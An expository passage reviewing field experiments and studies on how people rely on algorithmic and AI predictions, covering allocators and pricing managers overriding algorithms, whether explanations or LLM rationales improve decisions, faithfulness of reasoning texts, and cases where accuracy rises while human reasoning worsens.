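None of these participants had a prediction to override. *Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making Performance* (DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues, 2022), a working paper, reports a field experiment with people who did. They were allocators at a fashion company, who decide how many of each product to send to each shop. Brown identifies the company as Tapestry, the owner of Coach and Kate Spade, in *Why employees are more likely to second-guess interpretable algorithms*.

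For half of the decisions, allocators saw a recommendation from an interpretable rule, a weighted average of sales in the previous three weeks. For the other half, they saw a recommendation from an opaque machine-learning model, which they accepted more often. Where the rule and the model performed about equally well, overruling the interpretable rule led to more empty shelves, fewer sales and less revenue.

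An invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose the rule gives weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to the last three weeks, starting with the most recent, and a shop sold 18, 6 and 6 handbags in those weeks. The rule recommends

0.5 × 18 + 0.3 × 6 + 0.2 × 6 = 12

An allocator can see that the recommendation would have been 6 bags without last week's jump in sales. She might decide that a coach party caused the jump and send only 6. If the bag is becoming popular, the shop will run out. If the opaque model had recommended 12, she would not have seen how the jump affected the recommendation, so she would not have had that reason to reduce it.

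DeStefano and colleagues conducted 31 interviews with 14 employees, ten of them decision-makers. They found that allocators rejected the simple rule's recommendations because they overestimated their own understanding of complex processes, a pattern the paper calls "overconfident troubleshooting". According to Brown, allocators often made up stories that linked the rule's inputs to its output. This resembles the illusion of explanatory depth. An allocator can fully understand how the rule calculates a recommendation and still know very little about why people buy handbags.

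The experiment does not isolate the effect of being able to follow a model, because the two models differed in other ways. The simple rule used only the last three weeks of sales, while the opaque model used 16 weeks, as well as promotions and holidays. An allocator who knew that a holiday was coming therefore had relevant information that the simple rule lacked but the opaque model already used. This could have given her good reason to overrule the simple rule more often, although the poorer sales suggest that many of the overrides were mistakes.

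Allocators also knew that respected colleagues had helped to develop and test the opaque model. DeStefano and her coauthors think that this made uncertain allocators more willing to accept its recommendations, and Brown quotes the researchers attributing the result to colleagues' involvement combined with opacity. A company could separate the two effects by giving allocators identical recommendations, telling all of them that colleagues had helped, and letting only half see the calculation.

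### Managers who override prices

Tapestry's allocators mostly seem to have overridden the rule for bad reasons, but *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) found that some overrides are worth keeping. It studied Zalando, a large European online fashion shop where three of the paper's four authors worked. Each week, an algorithm forecasts demand for a product in each country at 15 possible discounts and chooses a discount of up to 70%. Category managers, who each follow one part of the product range, can override it to lower the price.

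A manager may know that a style of boot is going out of fashion before it shows in the sales figures. But managers set the same discount in every country, so a manager who is right about Germany may cut the price needlessly in Finland. Some managers also said they distrusted the algorithm because they could not see how it worked.

The researchers ran two experiments in which the company blocked overrides for a random selection of products. In the first, they did not tell the managers about the blocking. To limit the risk, they included only the half of the overrides that looked worst in the company's own profit margin forecasts. This experiment covered 32,897 products in 12 countries and lasted 15 days. Blocking the overrides raised prices by 30% and reduced revenue by 60%, but increased profit by 237%. The percentage increase in profit is relative to a small base, because some of the products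 would otherwise have lost money.

The second experiment covered about 650,000 products in eight countries for 13 days, and blocked overrides whether they looked good or bad. Among products for which managers had made an override, blocking it reduced revenue by 38% and had no detectable effect on profit overall. Blocking the half of overrides that looked better reduced profit, while blocking the half that looked worse seemed to increase it, though this time the increase was not statistically significant.

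The company could therefore do better by blocking some overrides than by accepting or rejecting all of them. But it is not clear that the good overrides were broken legs. If managers did better because they knew facts missing from the forecasts, it would be surprising that the forecasts could identify their best decisions. To prevent serious errors, Zalando limits how much the algorithm may change a price in one week, but managers can exceed these limits. Huelden and colleagues suggest that good overrides may therefore be cases where the forecast already favoured a larger discount than the algorithm was allowed to make, and the manager made it. The experiments can't distinguish this explanation from private knowledge about fashion. They were also too short to capture losses on clothes that stayed unsold because the price remained high.

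Evidence from hotels gives less support to the idea that managers' private knowledge improves their decisions. Garcia, Tolvanen and Wagner studied managers who received recommended room prices from an algorithm. Huelden and colleagues report the study's finding that managers who had private information, or thought they had it, did not necessarily set better prices. Some departures from the algorithm may not have been deliberate. According to the University of Salzburg's summary, *On the strategic interaction of AI advisors and human managers*, managers received so many recommendations that they found it hard to adjust their prices.

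People can also have a useful way of judging cases but apply it inconsistently. In *Automating the B2B Salesperson Pricing Decisions*, Karlinsky-Shichor and Netzer (2023) used past sales at an aluminium supplier to model how each salesperson set prices. In a field experiment, they showed salespeople their own model's recommended price for each sale, and profits rose. The models did not include anything a salesperson had noticed about the customer that day, so the gain came from applying her usual approach more consistently.

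## Does explaining the prediction lead to better decisions?

Tapestry's allocators could see how the simple rule worked, but they often overruled it when they should not have. Developers who add explanations to predictions hope that people will accept correct predictions and catch wrong ones. Researchers test this by giving people the same predictions with and without an explanation and counting how often they reach the right answer.

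### What the user may see

The doctor's software could explain its prediction of 31% in several ways. If it used an interpretable model, she could see the whole calculation and work out how the figure would change if the patient were ten years younger. If the model were too complex for that, the software could list the features that affected the prediction most for this patient, such as his heart failure, his age and the eleven nurse visits. For a text or an image, it could highlight the most important words or regions. It could also give a written rationale, a few sentences arguing for the prediction. Language models can now write one for almost any case. Or it could show her the underlying evidence, such as the scan and the laboratory report, and let her judge what it supports.

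Some of this should help. If "cancer" were near the top of the list and this morning's biopsy had ruled cancer out, the doctor would know that 31% was too high. If a radiologist could see that the AI had responded to the same shadow she had noticed, she would know not to count it as evidence twice.

Software can also show a confidence figure with its prediction. The figure gives no reasons, but it takes a second to read, so an explanation ought to improve decisions more than the figure does to be worth the reader's time.

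### A model people can follow

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) reports four experiments in which 3,800 people predicted the prices of flats in one New York neighbourhood with a model's help. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each flat and the same predicted price. The researchers varied only whether the model used two of the facts or all eight and whether its formula was visible or hidden, so any difference in what people did came from how the model was presented.

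In the first experiment, participants saw 12 flats. For each, they guessed what price the model would predict, saw its prediction and then made their own. The first ten flats were ordinary, but the last two had odd layouts, such as three bathrooms in 726 square feet, and the model's prices for them were badly wrong.

People who saw the formula with two facts were better at guessing the model's output. But they did not follow the model significantly more closely on the ordinary flats, where doing so would have helped because its predictions were generally more accurate than participants' own. People who saw a formula were also worse at correcting the model's large mistakes than people who saw none.

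An invented formula shows how this could happen. Suppose the model values a flat at $1,000 per square foot plus $200,000 per bathroom. The small flat with three bathrooms is then worth

726 × $1,000 + 3 × $200,000 = $1,326,000

The arithmetic in this sum is correct, but it is a mistake to apply it to a flat where the second and third bathrooms take up space that a buyer would rather use for something else. Someone busy checking the arithmetic may not think of that.

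Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think that the formula gave people too much to look at, so they overlooked the odd layout. The later experiments give this explanation some support. The second used lower prices, typical of the United States as a whole, and the results were much the same. In the third, people gave their own price before they saw the model, and those who saw a formula were no longer worse at correcting the model's mistakes. In the fourth, people did not guess the model's output. The disadvantage came back, but it disappeared when a message pointed out that a flat was unusual. The researchers had also suspected that people stuck too closely to their own guess of the model's output, but that can't be the whole explanation, because nobody made such a guess in the fourth experiment.

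The participants were members of the public, and an estate agent might notice three bathrooms in a tiny flat whatever else was on the screen. Still, the results cast some doubt on the argument that interpretable models make mistakes easier to find. Caruana and colleagues' doctors found the asthma effect by examining the model itself before anyone used it on a patient, which is a different task from spotting a bad prediction while working through a series of cases.

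### Explanations that raise agreement

Several earlier studies had reported that explanations made people more accurate. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that the AI alone did better in these studies than the people it was helping, even after they saw its explanations. In one study, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51.1% of the time alone and 74.6% with the AI, but the AI alone was right 87.0% of the time. Because the AI was more accurate than the people, anything that made them copy it more often would have raised their score.

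Suppose people choose between two options, so that anyone who rejects a wrong answer gives the right one. If the AI is right a share *a* of the time, an explanation changes people's accuracy by

*a* × (rise in agreement when the AI is right) − (1 − *a*) × (rise in agreement when it is wrong)

Suppose an explanation raises people's agreement with an AI's right answers from 90% to 95% and with its wrong answers from 40% to 60%. If the AI is right 80% of the time, people's accuracy doesn't change, because 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 20 = 0. If the AI is right 90% of the time, their accuracy rises by 2.5 percentage points. The explanation looks useful in the second case, although it has made people worse at telling the AI's right answers from its wrong ones.

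Bansal and colleagues therefore chose cases on which the AI, an older language model, was about as accurate as people. They recruited 1,626 people online, some of whom did not pass the screening. Participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive or negative, or answered logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test. They learned the right answer after each review or question.

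On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI alone 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence were right 89% of the time. Doing better together than either does alone is called human-AI synergy. When the AI also highlighted the words that had most influenced its answer, accuracy was 88%. Explanations brought no significant gain over showing the confidence figure on the book reviews or the LSAT either.

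Explanations had no average effect, but they raised accuracy in some cases and lowered it in others. They made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether or not it was right. On the beer reviews and the LSAT, an explanation of the AI's answer made people less accurate when the AI was wrong. On the book reviews, however, people caught more of the AI's mistakes with the highlights than without them. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most of those mistakes were obvious, so people may have learned to rely on the AI less.

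Better explanations did not solve the problem. Some participants saw highlights that a researcher had chosen by hand, but these did not significantly improve accuracy. For the LSAT, the researchers condensed a preparation book's explanations of the right answers and wrote their own arguments for the wrong answers in the same tone. So when the AI chose a wrong answer, participants read a competent argument for it.

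The researchers also tried showing people arguments for the AI's two leading answers whenever it was unsure. People then agreed less often with its uncertain predictions but were no more accurate. One likely reason is that someone who doubts the AI's answer still has to find the right one.

### Rationales from language models

A language model's prose is more fluent than a set of highlighted words, so its explanations might work better, or mislead people more. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Kozuch Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 320 people recruited online. Participants read facts about a person and judged whether a student would pass a course, or whether an adult in a census earned more than a certain amount. All saw a prediction from GPT-4o, a 2024 language model, which was right roughly 70% of the time. A quarter got no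 explanation, and the rest read one that the model had written in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

The researchers had expected accuracy to fall as the explanations became more persuasive, but accuracy did not differ significantly between the four groups (p = 0.44). People followed the AI more often when they read an explanation, although the increase over the prediction alone was significant only for the neutral style. The extreme style seems to have put some people off.

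Marusich and colleagues also found that people shown only the prediction followed the AI more often when it was right than when it was wrong. Adding an explanation made people agree with the AI more, but much of the extra agreement was with wrong predictions, so this gap shrank. They had not planned this analysis, but Bansal and colleagues found a matching pattern with a much weaker model and highlighted words as explanations. Marusich and colleagues do not expect newer models to change the result much, because those models wrote similar explanations when given the same instructions, but they have not tested this on people.

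Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, found that the effect of explanations can depend a great deal on the task. They first gave 27 students visual puzzles in which one picture is missing from a pattern. The students answered alone, then could revise their choice after seeing the AI's answer and again after seeing an explanation, which was either a written rationale or a heatmap of the parts of the image that had affected the AI's answer. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after they saw the AI's answer, and was 48.8% after the explanation. Their confidence hardly changed when they saw the AI's answer but rose after the explanation, even though their accuracy did not.

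In a second experiment, 100 students each solved ten such puzzles, and the AI was right on six of them. Students working alone were right 24.6% of the time, while those who saw the AI's answer were right between 53.5% and 60.5% of the time. Accuracy did not differ significantly between students who saw only the answer and those who also saw a rationale, a heatmap or the AI's probability for each option.

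The third experiment used LSAT questions and another 80 students, 20 in each group. The AI was ChatGPT-5, and the researchers again chose questions so that it answered six out of ten correctly.

| Shown with the AI's answer | Accepted the answer when it was right | Found the right answer when the AI was wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Probability for each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
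| Rationale by human experts | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Rationale by the language model | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

Here the model's rationales helped people both to accept right answers and to correct wrong ones. Only the students who read the model's rationales scored above 60%, the score they would have got by copying the AI. The human experts' rationales, taken from Bansal and colleagues' experiment, were again much less useful.

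Cohen and colleagues suggest that a written argument suits a question that is itself a written argument, whereas readers have to translate a written explanation of a visual puzzle back into shapes. This is plausible, but the two tasks also used different AI models and different explanations, so the experiments can't show which difference mattered. The groups were small, and all the students had a background in science or technology. The paper also reports the same test statistic for overall accuracy and for correcting the AI's mistakes, which may be an error. The gap of 24 percentage points between showing people the model's rationales and showing them only its answer is large enough to take seriously, but the experiment needs to be repeated with more people.

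### Evidence or a rationale

Fact-checking software can show people the documents behind its verdict. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 people to check eight claims, such as that a windmill can never generate as much energy as it took to build. An AI based on Qwen2.5, a language model from 2024, judged each claim true or false and gave its certainty. Half of its verdicts were wrong. Participants could open two documents that the AI had based its verdict on, and then either used the verdict or said that the claim needed more research. One group also read a rationale for the verdict, another read an explanation of why the AI was more or less certain, and a third read neither.

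Participants used 73% of the right verdicts and 36% of the wrong ones, and explanations did not significantly change either figure. Participants said they had relied on the documents in 68% of their decisions, more than on anything else. In the group without explanations, 83% of people opened both documents for every claim, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups that had explanations. Some people therefore seem to have read the explanation instead of some of the evidence.

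Every group had the documents, so the experiment does not show how much the documents themselves improved decisions. Having them may explain why the rationales did no detectable harm, since anyone who doubted a rationale could check it against the text. Participants said that mismatches between the rationales and the documents helped them spot errors in the AI's logic.

People may also read less of the evidence in everyday use than in Warren and colleagues' study, which put the documents one click away on the same screen. The researchers cite earlier studies in which only 10% to 28% of people followed links to outside sources. In their own pilot, though, participants who had to say whether a claim was true often read the documents and ignored the AI, so the researchers changed the task to deciding whether to use the AI's verdict. When the evidence is short and easy to judge, a person may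 not need the prediction.

### Making an answer cheap to check

These mixed results make more sense if people weigh the effort of checking a prediction against the benefit of a right answer, as Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. An explanation reduces over-reliance when it makes checking much easier.

The threshold rule for umbrellas applies here too, with checking as the precaution. Checking is worthwhile when *e* × L is greater than *c*, where *e* is the probability that the AI is wrong, L is the cost of a wrong answer and *c* is the value of the effort that checking takes. Suppose the AI is wrong 20% of the time and a mistake costs 50 cents. Checking is then worth up to 10 cents of effort. If checking takes only 2 cents of effort, people will check with or without an explanation. If it takes 30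 cents, they will accept the AI's answer unless an explanation brings the effort below 10 cents. An explanation that only reduces it to 25 cents will not lead them to check.

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the idea in five experiments with 731 people, using mazes with four possible exits. A simulated AI named one exit and was right 80% of the time. It explained its answer by highlighting a path to that exit, which went through a wall when the answer was wrong. In the first experiment, the path made no difference to over-reliance in small and medium mazes, but reduced it in large ones, which take much longer to solve alone. The researchers had expected a reduction in medium mazes too, so their account did not correctly predict how large a maze had to be for the path to help.

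In the other experiments, people over-relied less when the explanation was easier to follow or when a right answer earned them more money. A list of directions such as "left, up, right" takes more effort to follow than a highlighted path, because the reader has to trace it through the maze. People also valued explanations more when they were easier to use or came with harder mazes.

The account fits much of the other evidence, though only in hindsight. People shown highlighted words in a beer review still have to read the rest, because the part that changes its meaning may not be highlighted. A formula for the price of a flat lets people check the arithmetic, but the arithmetic was already correct. The LSAT rationales may have helped because students could compare each step with the question.

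An explanation can also lead people to check less. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) tracked the eyes of 16 hospital staff, most of them ward managers, as they considered a program's advice on changing a shift plan. Each participant judged six suggestions with a short reason, such as "reduction of overstaffing", and six without. With the reasons, the median share of time spent looking at the advice rose from 18.8% to 23.7%, and the share spent on the plan fell from 71.2% to 63.5%. Participants accepted about the same number of suggestions either way, on average 4.50 out of six with reasons and 4.44 without.

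Rollwagen and colleagues think the reasons made it less necessary to check the plan by eye. But people also had more text to read beside the advice, which would draw their eyes there even if they trusted the advice no more than before. The researchers did not report whether the suggestions people accepted were good, so the shift in attention could have saved time or let mistakes through.

The same study found problems with confidence figures, which did well in Bansal and colleagues' experiment. The staff also saw forecasts of how much care patients would need, some with a shaded band that was wider on days when the forecast was less certain. Many staff could not pick out the most and least certain days, even though they could click a button to see an explanation of the band. Seeing the bands also made the staff less confident in their decisions.

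In the mazes, a path that reaches an exit without crossing a wall proves that the exit is right. The software can't give the doctor similar proof that her patient's risk is 31%, because the outcome is still in the future. She can check only parts of the prediction, such as whether the software has the right diagnosis. An explanation may therefore help her catch a wrong input but still leave her unable to tell whether the model weighs its inputs properly.

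### Is the explanation true of the model?

An explanation can help someone reach the right answer even if it doesn't describe how the model made its prediction. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it correctly describes what produced the prediction. The formula of an interpretable model is faithful by definition, but a post-hoc explanation may not be, and a reader usually can't tell whether it is faithful from the explanation itself.

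The rationales in these experiments sometimes had little connection to how the AI made its prediction or whether the prediction was right. Bansal and colleagues wrote LSAT rationales that had nothing to do with how their AI chose its answers, but the rationales still made people more likely to agree with it. Marusich and colleagues used only cases in which GPT-4o made the same prediction under all three sets of instructions. It argued mildly or forcefully depending on the instructions, so participants could not use the force of the argument to judge how likely the prediction was to be right. The nurse-scheduling program, by contrast, gave faithful reasons, naming the problem in the plan that each suggested change would reduce most. These reasons did not detectably change how much advice people accepted.

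Many recent language models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and readers may take this text as a record of how the model reached its answer. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) tested whether people can tell which sentences in such a text influenced later ones. They used school mathematics problems that two models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3, had solved correctly. To test whether one sentence influenced a later one, they deleted the earlier sentence, kept the rest, and had the model write the later sentence again. If its meaning changed, they counted it as dependent on the deleted sentence.

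They then gave 80 people with university degrees 50 questions of this kind. Each question showed a sentence and four earlier ones, and participants had to pick the only one that had influenced it. They were right 29% of the time (guessing would have given 25%). Nobody got more than 48% right, and spending longer on a question did not help. Participants did better on DeepSeek-R1's texts (37.8%) than on Qwen-3's (20.9%). On half of the questions, at least half of the participants agreed on an answer, but that answer was right only about 40% of the time.

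In one example, the model was solving a problem about James, who runs 60-metre sprints, and wrote "Each sprint is 60 meters." Deleting an earlier sentence that gave the same distance did not change what the model wrote, although a reader would naturally trace the statement to that sentence. The deletion presumably had no effect because the distance was also in the problem. Deleting "Hmm, let me break this down step by step" did change the output, and the model instead began by considering what it should find first.

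The example also shows a limit of the test. The model may have taken the steps in a different order and reached the same total. A reader who chose the sentence with the distance correctly identified what supports the model's next sentence, even though something else led the model to write it. Levy and colleagues therefore show that people can't easily reconstruct a model's process from its text, at least for these two models and simple problems. They do not show that the reasoning in the text is bad, or that someone who checked it would be misled about the answer.

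How much an explanation's faithfulness matters depends on what the reader wants to know. A student deciding whether an LSAT answer is right can test the rationale against the question, whether or not the model used that argument. The radiologist who has seen a shadow needs to know what the AI responded to. If the software highlights her shadow but the model responded to something else in the image, she will mistake separate evidence for a repetition of her own and give it too little weight.

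## Can decisions get more accurate while the reasoning gets worse?

If software makes the right diagnosis but highlights the wrong part of the X-ray, a radiologist who trusts it will treat the patient correctly but may learn something false about what the disease looks like. Most experiments on explanations scored only the answer, so this case would count as a success.

### Right decisions for bad reasons

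Consider a doctor who sees patients with a cough and a fever and has to decide whether to prescribe antibiotics, which work against bacterial pneumonia but not against viruses. A shadow on the X-ray, together with a blood test that usually points to bacteria, is good evidence for prescribing them. Green phlegm is poor evidence, because people with viral infections often have it too. If "right" means only that the decision suits the illness the patient turns out to have, there are four combinations:

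| | Sound reasoning | Unsound reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Right decision | She prescribes because of the X-ray and blood test, and he has bacterial pneumonia | She prescribes because his phlegm is green, and he happens to have bacterial pneumonia |
| Wrong decision | She prescribes because of the X-ray and blood test, but he has a virus | She prescribes because his phlegm is green, and he has a cold |

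Suppose a doctor makes the right decision for 75 of 100 patients on her own, 65 times for sound reasons. With software that predicts pneumonia, she is right about 85 patients, but she looks less carefully at the X-rays and has sound reasons for only 50 of those decisions. Her accuracy has risen while her reasoning has got worse. These 100 patients are better off, but her worse reasoning will matter when the software fails, or when she has to decide something it does not predict, such as what to do if a patient is no better after three days.

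This count includes "the software predicted pneumonia" among the unsound reasons, which may be unfair if the software has a good record. This objection affects how to interpret several of the studies on reasoning.

### Measuring reasoning apart from accuracy

The most direct method is to have people write down their reasons and ask experts to grade those reasons. A grader would notice the green phlegm. But graders see only the text, and a doctor can copy a good argument from a chatbot without understanding it, or come up with her reasons after deciding.

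People cannot copy an AI's answers when their knowledge is tested without it. *Confident Teacher, Confident Student?* (2024) reports an experiment in which people classified images with an AI's help. Explanations considerably improved their performance while they had the AI, especially when it was certain of its prediction, but did not notably improve their knowledge afterwards. Decisions therefore improved without a matching gain in knowledge, but the experiment did not show that knowledge declined.

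Researchers can also ask people to predict what the AI will do with a new case. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) uses this method, and points out that earlier studies of incorrect explanations measured only people's accuracy when working with an AI. Those results could reflect changes in trust rather than understanding. However, the method tests how well people understand the AI, and a doctor who can predict what her software will do may still know little about lungs.

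The most demanding test of reasoning uses new cases that differ from the old ones in a relevant way. At a clinic where green phlegm and pneumonia happen to occur together, a doctor who diagnoses pneumonia from phlegm may do as well as a colleague who reads X-rays properly, but she will do worse at a clinic where the two don't occur together.

### Doctors with a chatbot

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial that used doctors' written reasons as its main measure. Fifty American doctors had an hour to work through up to six difficult cases, based on real patients whose details had never been made public. All could use their normal reference works and search engines, and a randomly chosen half could also use GPT-4, a leading language model at the time.

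For each case, the doctors wrote three possible diagnoses, the findings for and against each one, a final diagnosis and up to three next steps, such as further tests. Graders who did not know which doctors had used GPT-4 gave points for each part. A doctor got no points for listing a wrong diagnosis, but still got points for the findings if they reasoned well about it. The score therefore depended mostly on the reasoning, though the final diagnosis counted too.

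The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. The estimated difference was 2 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 4 points worse to 8 points better. In a separate analysis of the final diagnosis, the odds of a correct one were 1.4 times as high with GPT-4, but the interval ran from 0.7 to 2.8. The trial therefore detected neither better decisions nor worse reasoning, though it was too small to rule out a modest change in either.

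GPT-4 alone, with instructions that the researchers had refined, scored 92%, much better than the doctors who used it. A doctor who had pasted GPT-4's answers into the form would probably have raised her score by more than ten points without understanding the case any better. With this grading, higher scores in a later trial could mean that the doctors reasoned better or that they copied more.

Some later trials did find gains. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) summarises them as modest on patient-care tasks, and perhaps larger when doctors have been trained in AI or when the software is built for joint work. In the patient-care trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, 92 doctors planned the next steps for patients in five cases. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained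 physicians* tested 60 doctors who had already been trained in AI. *From Tool to Teammate* replaced the ordinary chatbot with a version of GPT-4 instructed to support joint reasoning, and graded written answers much like those in the trial by Goh and colleagues.

Other researchers planted errors in the AI's advice. *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) sets out a trial in which doctors could consult ChatGPT-4o. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, reports that 44 doctors took part, all of whom had taken a 20-hour course on AI. Some received the model's normal advice on six written cases, and others received advice with serious errors in three of the six. The doctors given the faulty advice reasoned less accurately.

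The course did not fully protect the doctors from bad advice, but the trial can't show whether it helped, because it included no untrained doctors. It also had no group working without AI, so it doesn't show that the faulty advice made doctors do worse than they would have alone. And it concerns cases where the advice was wrong, so both decisions and reasoning could be expected to get worse. To test whether someone can reach a right answer and still end up with worse reasoning, researchers have to pair correct advice with a bad explanation.

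### Correct advice with an incorrect explanation

*Don't Be Fooled* (Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues, 2025) reports a study in which 160 people classified buildings by architectural style with an AI's help. Suppose the AI correctly labels a building as Art Deco but gives pointed arches as the reason, although these are typical of Gothic buildings. A participant who accepts the label gets the answer right, but may look for pointed arches the next time she has to recognise Art Deco.

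When correct advice came with incorrect explanations, people picked up flawed reasoning, which made them worse at doing the task on their own afterwards. The researchers call this a misinformation effect. Of all the studies here, this one gives the clearest evidence that people can end up with worse reasons after receiving a correct prediction.

However, the experiment does not show decisions improving while reasoning gets worse. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* notes that the incorrect explanations also reduced accuracy while people still had the AI's help. Because the experiment supplied the wrong explanations, it also can't show how often software produces them in ordinary use.

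### Learning selectively from explanations

People may also change their beliefs after seeing explanations with no obvious error. In *Expl(AI)ned* (Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz, 2021), 607 people played a lending game. The lender could keep ten units of money or give them to a borrower, who would return either 20 or nothing. Lenders saw ten facts about each borrower, such as their gender and how patient, competitive or agreeable they were.

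Lenders first decided on ten borrowers without help. They then decided on 20 more with an AI that predicted whether the borrower would repay. About half the lenders also saw coloured bars showing how much each fact about the borrower had raised or lowered the predicted chance of repayment. Finally, all the lenders decided on the original ten borrowers again, without the AI. No lender found out whether any borrower had repaid, so the researchers could separate the effect of the bars from learning through results.

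The bars showed that competitiveness mattered most to the AI's prediction, followed by patience and gender, and that agreeableness mattered little. While people could see the bars, they relied more on the first three facts and less on agreeableness. They also overrode the AI's prediction more often, in 27.8% of decisions compared with 22.6% among people who saw no bars. In the experiments by Bansal, Marusich and their colleagues, by contrast, explanations tended to increase agreement with the AI.

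After the AI was gone, people continued to give competitiveness, patience and gender more weight than they had at the start. But agreeableness, one of the facts they had relied on most before they saw the AI, went back to its old weight. They had kept only the lessons that supported what they already believed. These changes occurred mainly among people who thought at least 75% of the AI's predictions were right.

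Bauer and colleagues call this confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits one's existing beliefs. This is plausible, but it is harder to say whether people's reasoning got worse. The AI was right about 69.8% of the borrowers, so some of what people learned from it may have been true. The bars also describe the model rather than the borrowers. If agreeable people tend to be patient, a model that already uses patience may give agreeableness little weight, even if agreeable people do repay more often. So a lender who kept valuing agreeableness was not necessarily ignoring the evidence.

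The extra weight on gender is more troubling, because the bars showed being male as a mark against a borrower and people continued to treat it that way when they decided without the AI. The published version, *Expl(AI)ned* (Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz, 2023), adds a study of 153 property professionals who estimated the asking prices of German flats. The paper concludes that misconceptions can persist and even accumulate when people learn selectively from explanations, and that the changed beliefs can affect decisions in related areas.

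### Predicting well with the wrong account

If an account predicts well, people may have no reason to notice that it is wrong. *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms* (Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues, 2026) tested 1,250 Americans on 25 algorithms for ranking political posts on social media. Each participant saw posts that one algorithm had ranked, practised with feedback, and then predicted which of two new posts the algorithm would rank higher. Participants also described how they thought the algorithm worked.

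Participants who described the algorithm completely correctly were right 97.5% of the time, while those who described it completely wrongly were right 55% of the time, little better than guessing. But about 100 people, 8% of participants, were right at least 80% of the time even though their descriptions matched the algorithm weakly or not at all.

One participant, predicting how an algorithm would rank posts, put the post with fewer words first and was right 87% of the time. The algorithm actually took the number of likes, subtracted 20 times the number of retweets and divided the result by the number of views. Two other participants predicted a different algorithm almost perfectly by ranking posts that were 15 to 17 days old lower, although that algorithm counted first-person pronouns. These rules worked because of patterns in the particular posts the researchers had used.

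A more natural mistake occurred when the algorithm ranked posts only by likes. Participants often thought that it also used replies, retweets or views. They still predicted well because each of these measures gave the same order as likes in every pair the researchers compared. Participants could have discovered the mistake from a post with many likes and few replies, but not from more practice on pairs like these.

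Only 133 participants gave a description that matched their algorithm completely or closely. So among those who predicted at least 80% correctly, about two in five or more gave a description that was wrong or only partly right. This share depends on the algorithms, many of which the researchers had designed to be hard to guess. Even so, a high score at predicting an AI is weak evidence of understanding unless the test includes cases where competing explanations lead to different predictions.

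### "It has been right in nine of ten such cases"

If Durán and Jongsma are right, a doctor can be justified in believing a prediction she cannot explain. Suppose she prescribes antibiotics because the software has been right in nine of ten similar cases. The strength of this reason for a single decision depends on which cases count as similar and on what else she knows.

Suppose the software is right about 90% of these patients and she is right about 75% on her own, and that their mistakes are independent. If they disagree about whether a patient has bacterial pneumonia, she can no longer count on nine in ten, because the disagreement makes it more likely that the software is wrong. Among 1,000 patients, the software alone will be right about

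0.90 × 0.25 × 1,000 = 225

and she alone will be right about

0.10 × 0.75 × 1,000 = 75

The software is therefore right in 225 of 300 disagreements, or 75%. That is still a good reason to follow it, even if she has no idea why it made its prediction. But sometimes she may have evidence about a patient that the software's record leaves out. If evidence of that kind makes her right 95% of the time, the same calculation gives 45 patients where only the software is right and 95 where only she is. Although its record has not changed, the software is then right in only about 32% of disagreements, so she should follow her own judgement.

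She also needs the track record for the kind of prediction she is considering. Sánchez describes an independent test of the Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of American hospitals used to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Across 38,455 hospital stays, the model detected 33% of sepsis cases and correctly gave no warning for 83% of the other patients. Only 12% of its warnings were correct.

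These figures imply that about 7% of the patients had sepsis and that the model was right about roughly 80% of all patients. A program that never gave a warning would have been right about 93% of them, so the model's overall accuracy is not a good reason to act on its warnings. Doctors who received the warnings one patient at a time could not see this, and any of them who cited the software's record would have been guessing what it was.

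A short run of successes can also mislead. In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that Sánchez also describes, 27 radiologists classified 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When a suggestion was wrong, the most experienced radiologists classified 45.5% of mammograms correctly, down from 82.3% when it was right, and the others did worse still. Ten successes in a row are limited evidence, since a tool that is right 75% of the time will get all of a set of ten right about once in 18 sets. The radiologists also had the mammograms, so they did not have to rely on the tool's record alone.

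Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a trial in which doctors using ChatGPT-5.1 see the tool's average accuracy and a colour-coded confidence signal for each case. The trial tests whether this makes them less likely to accept wrong advice uncritically. Showing this information can help only if the signal distinguishes the cases in which the tool is likely to be wrong.

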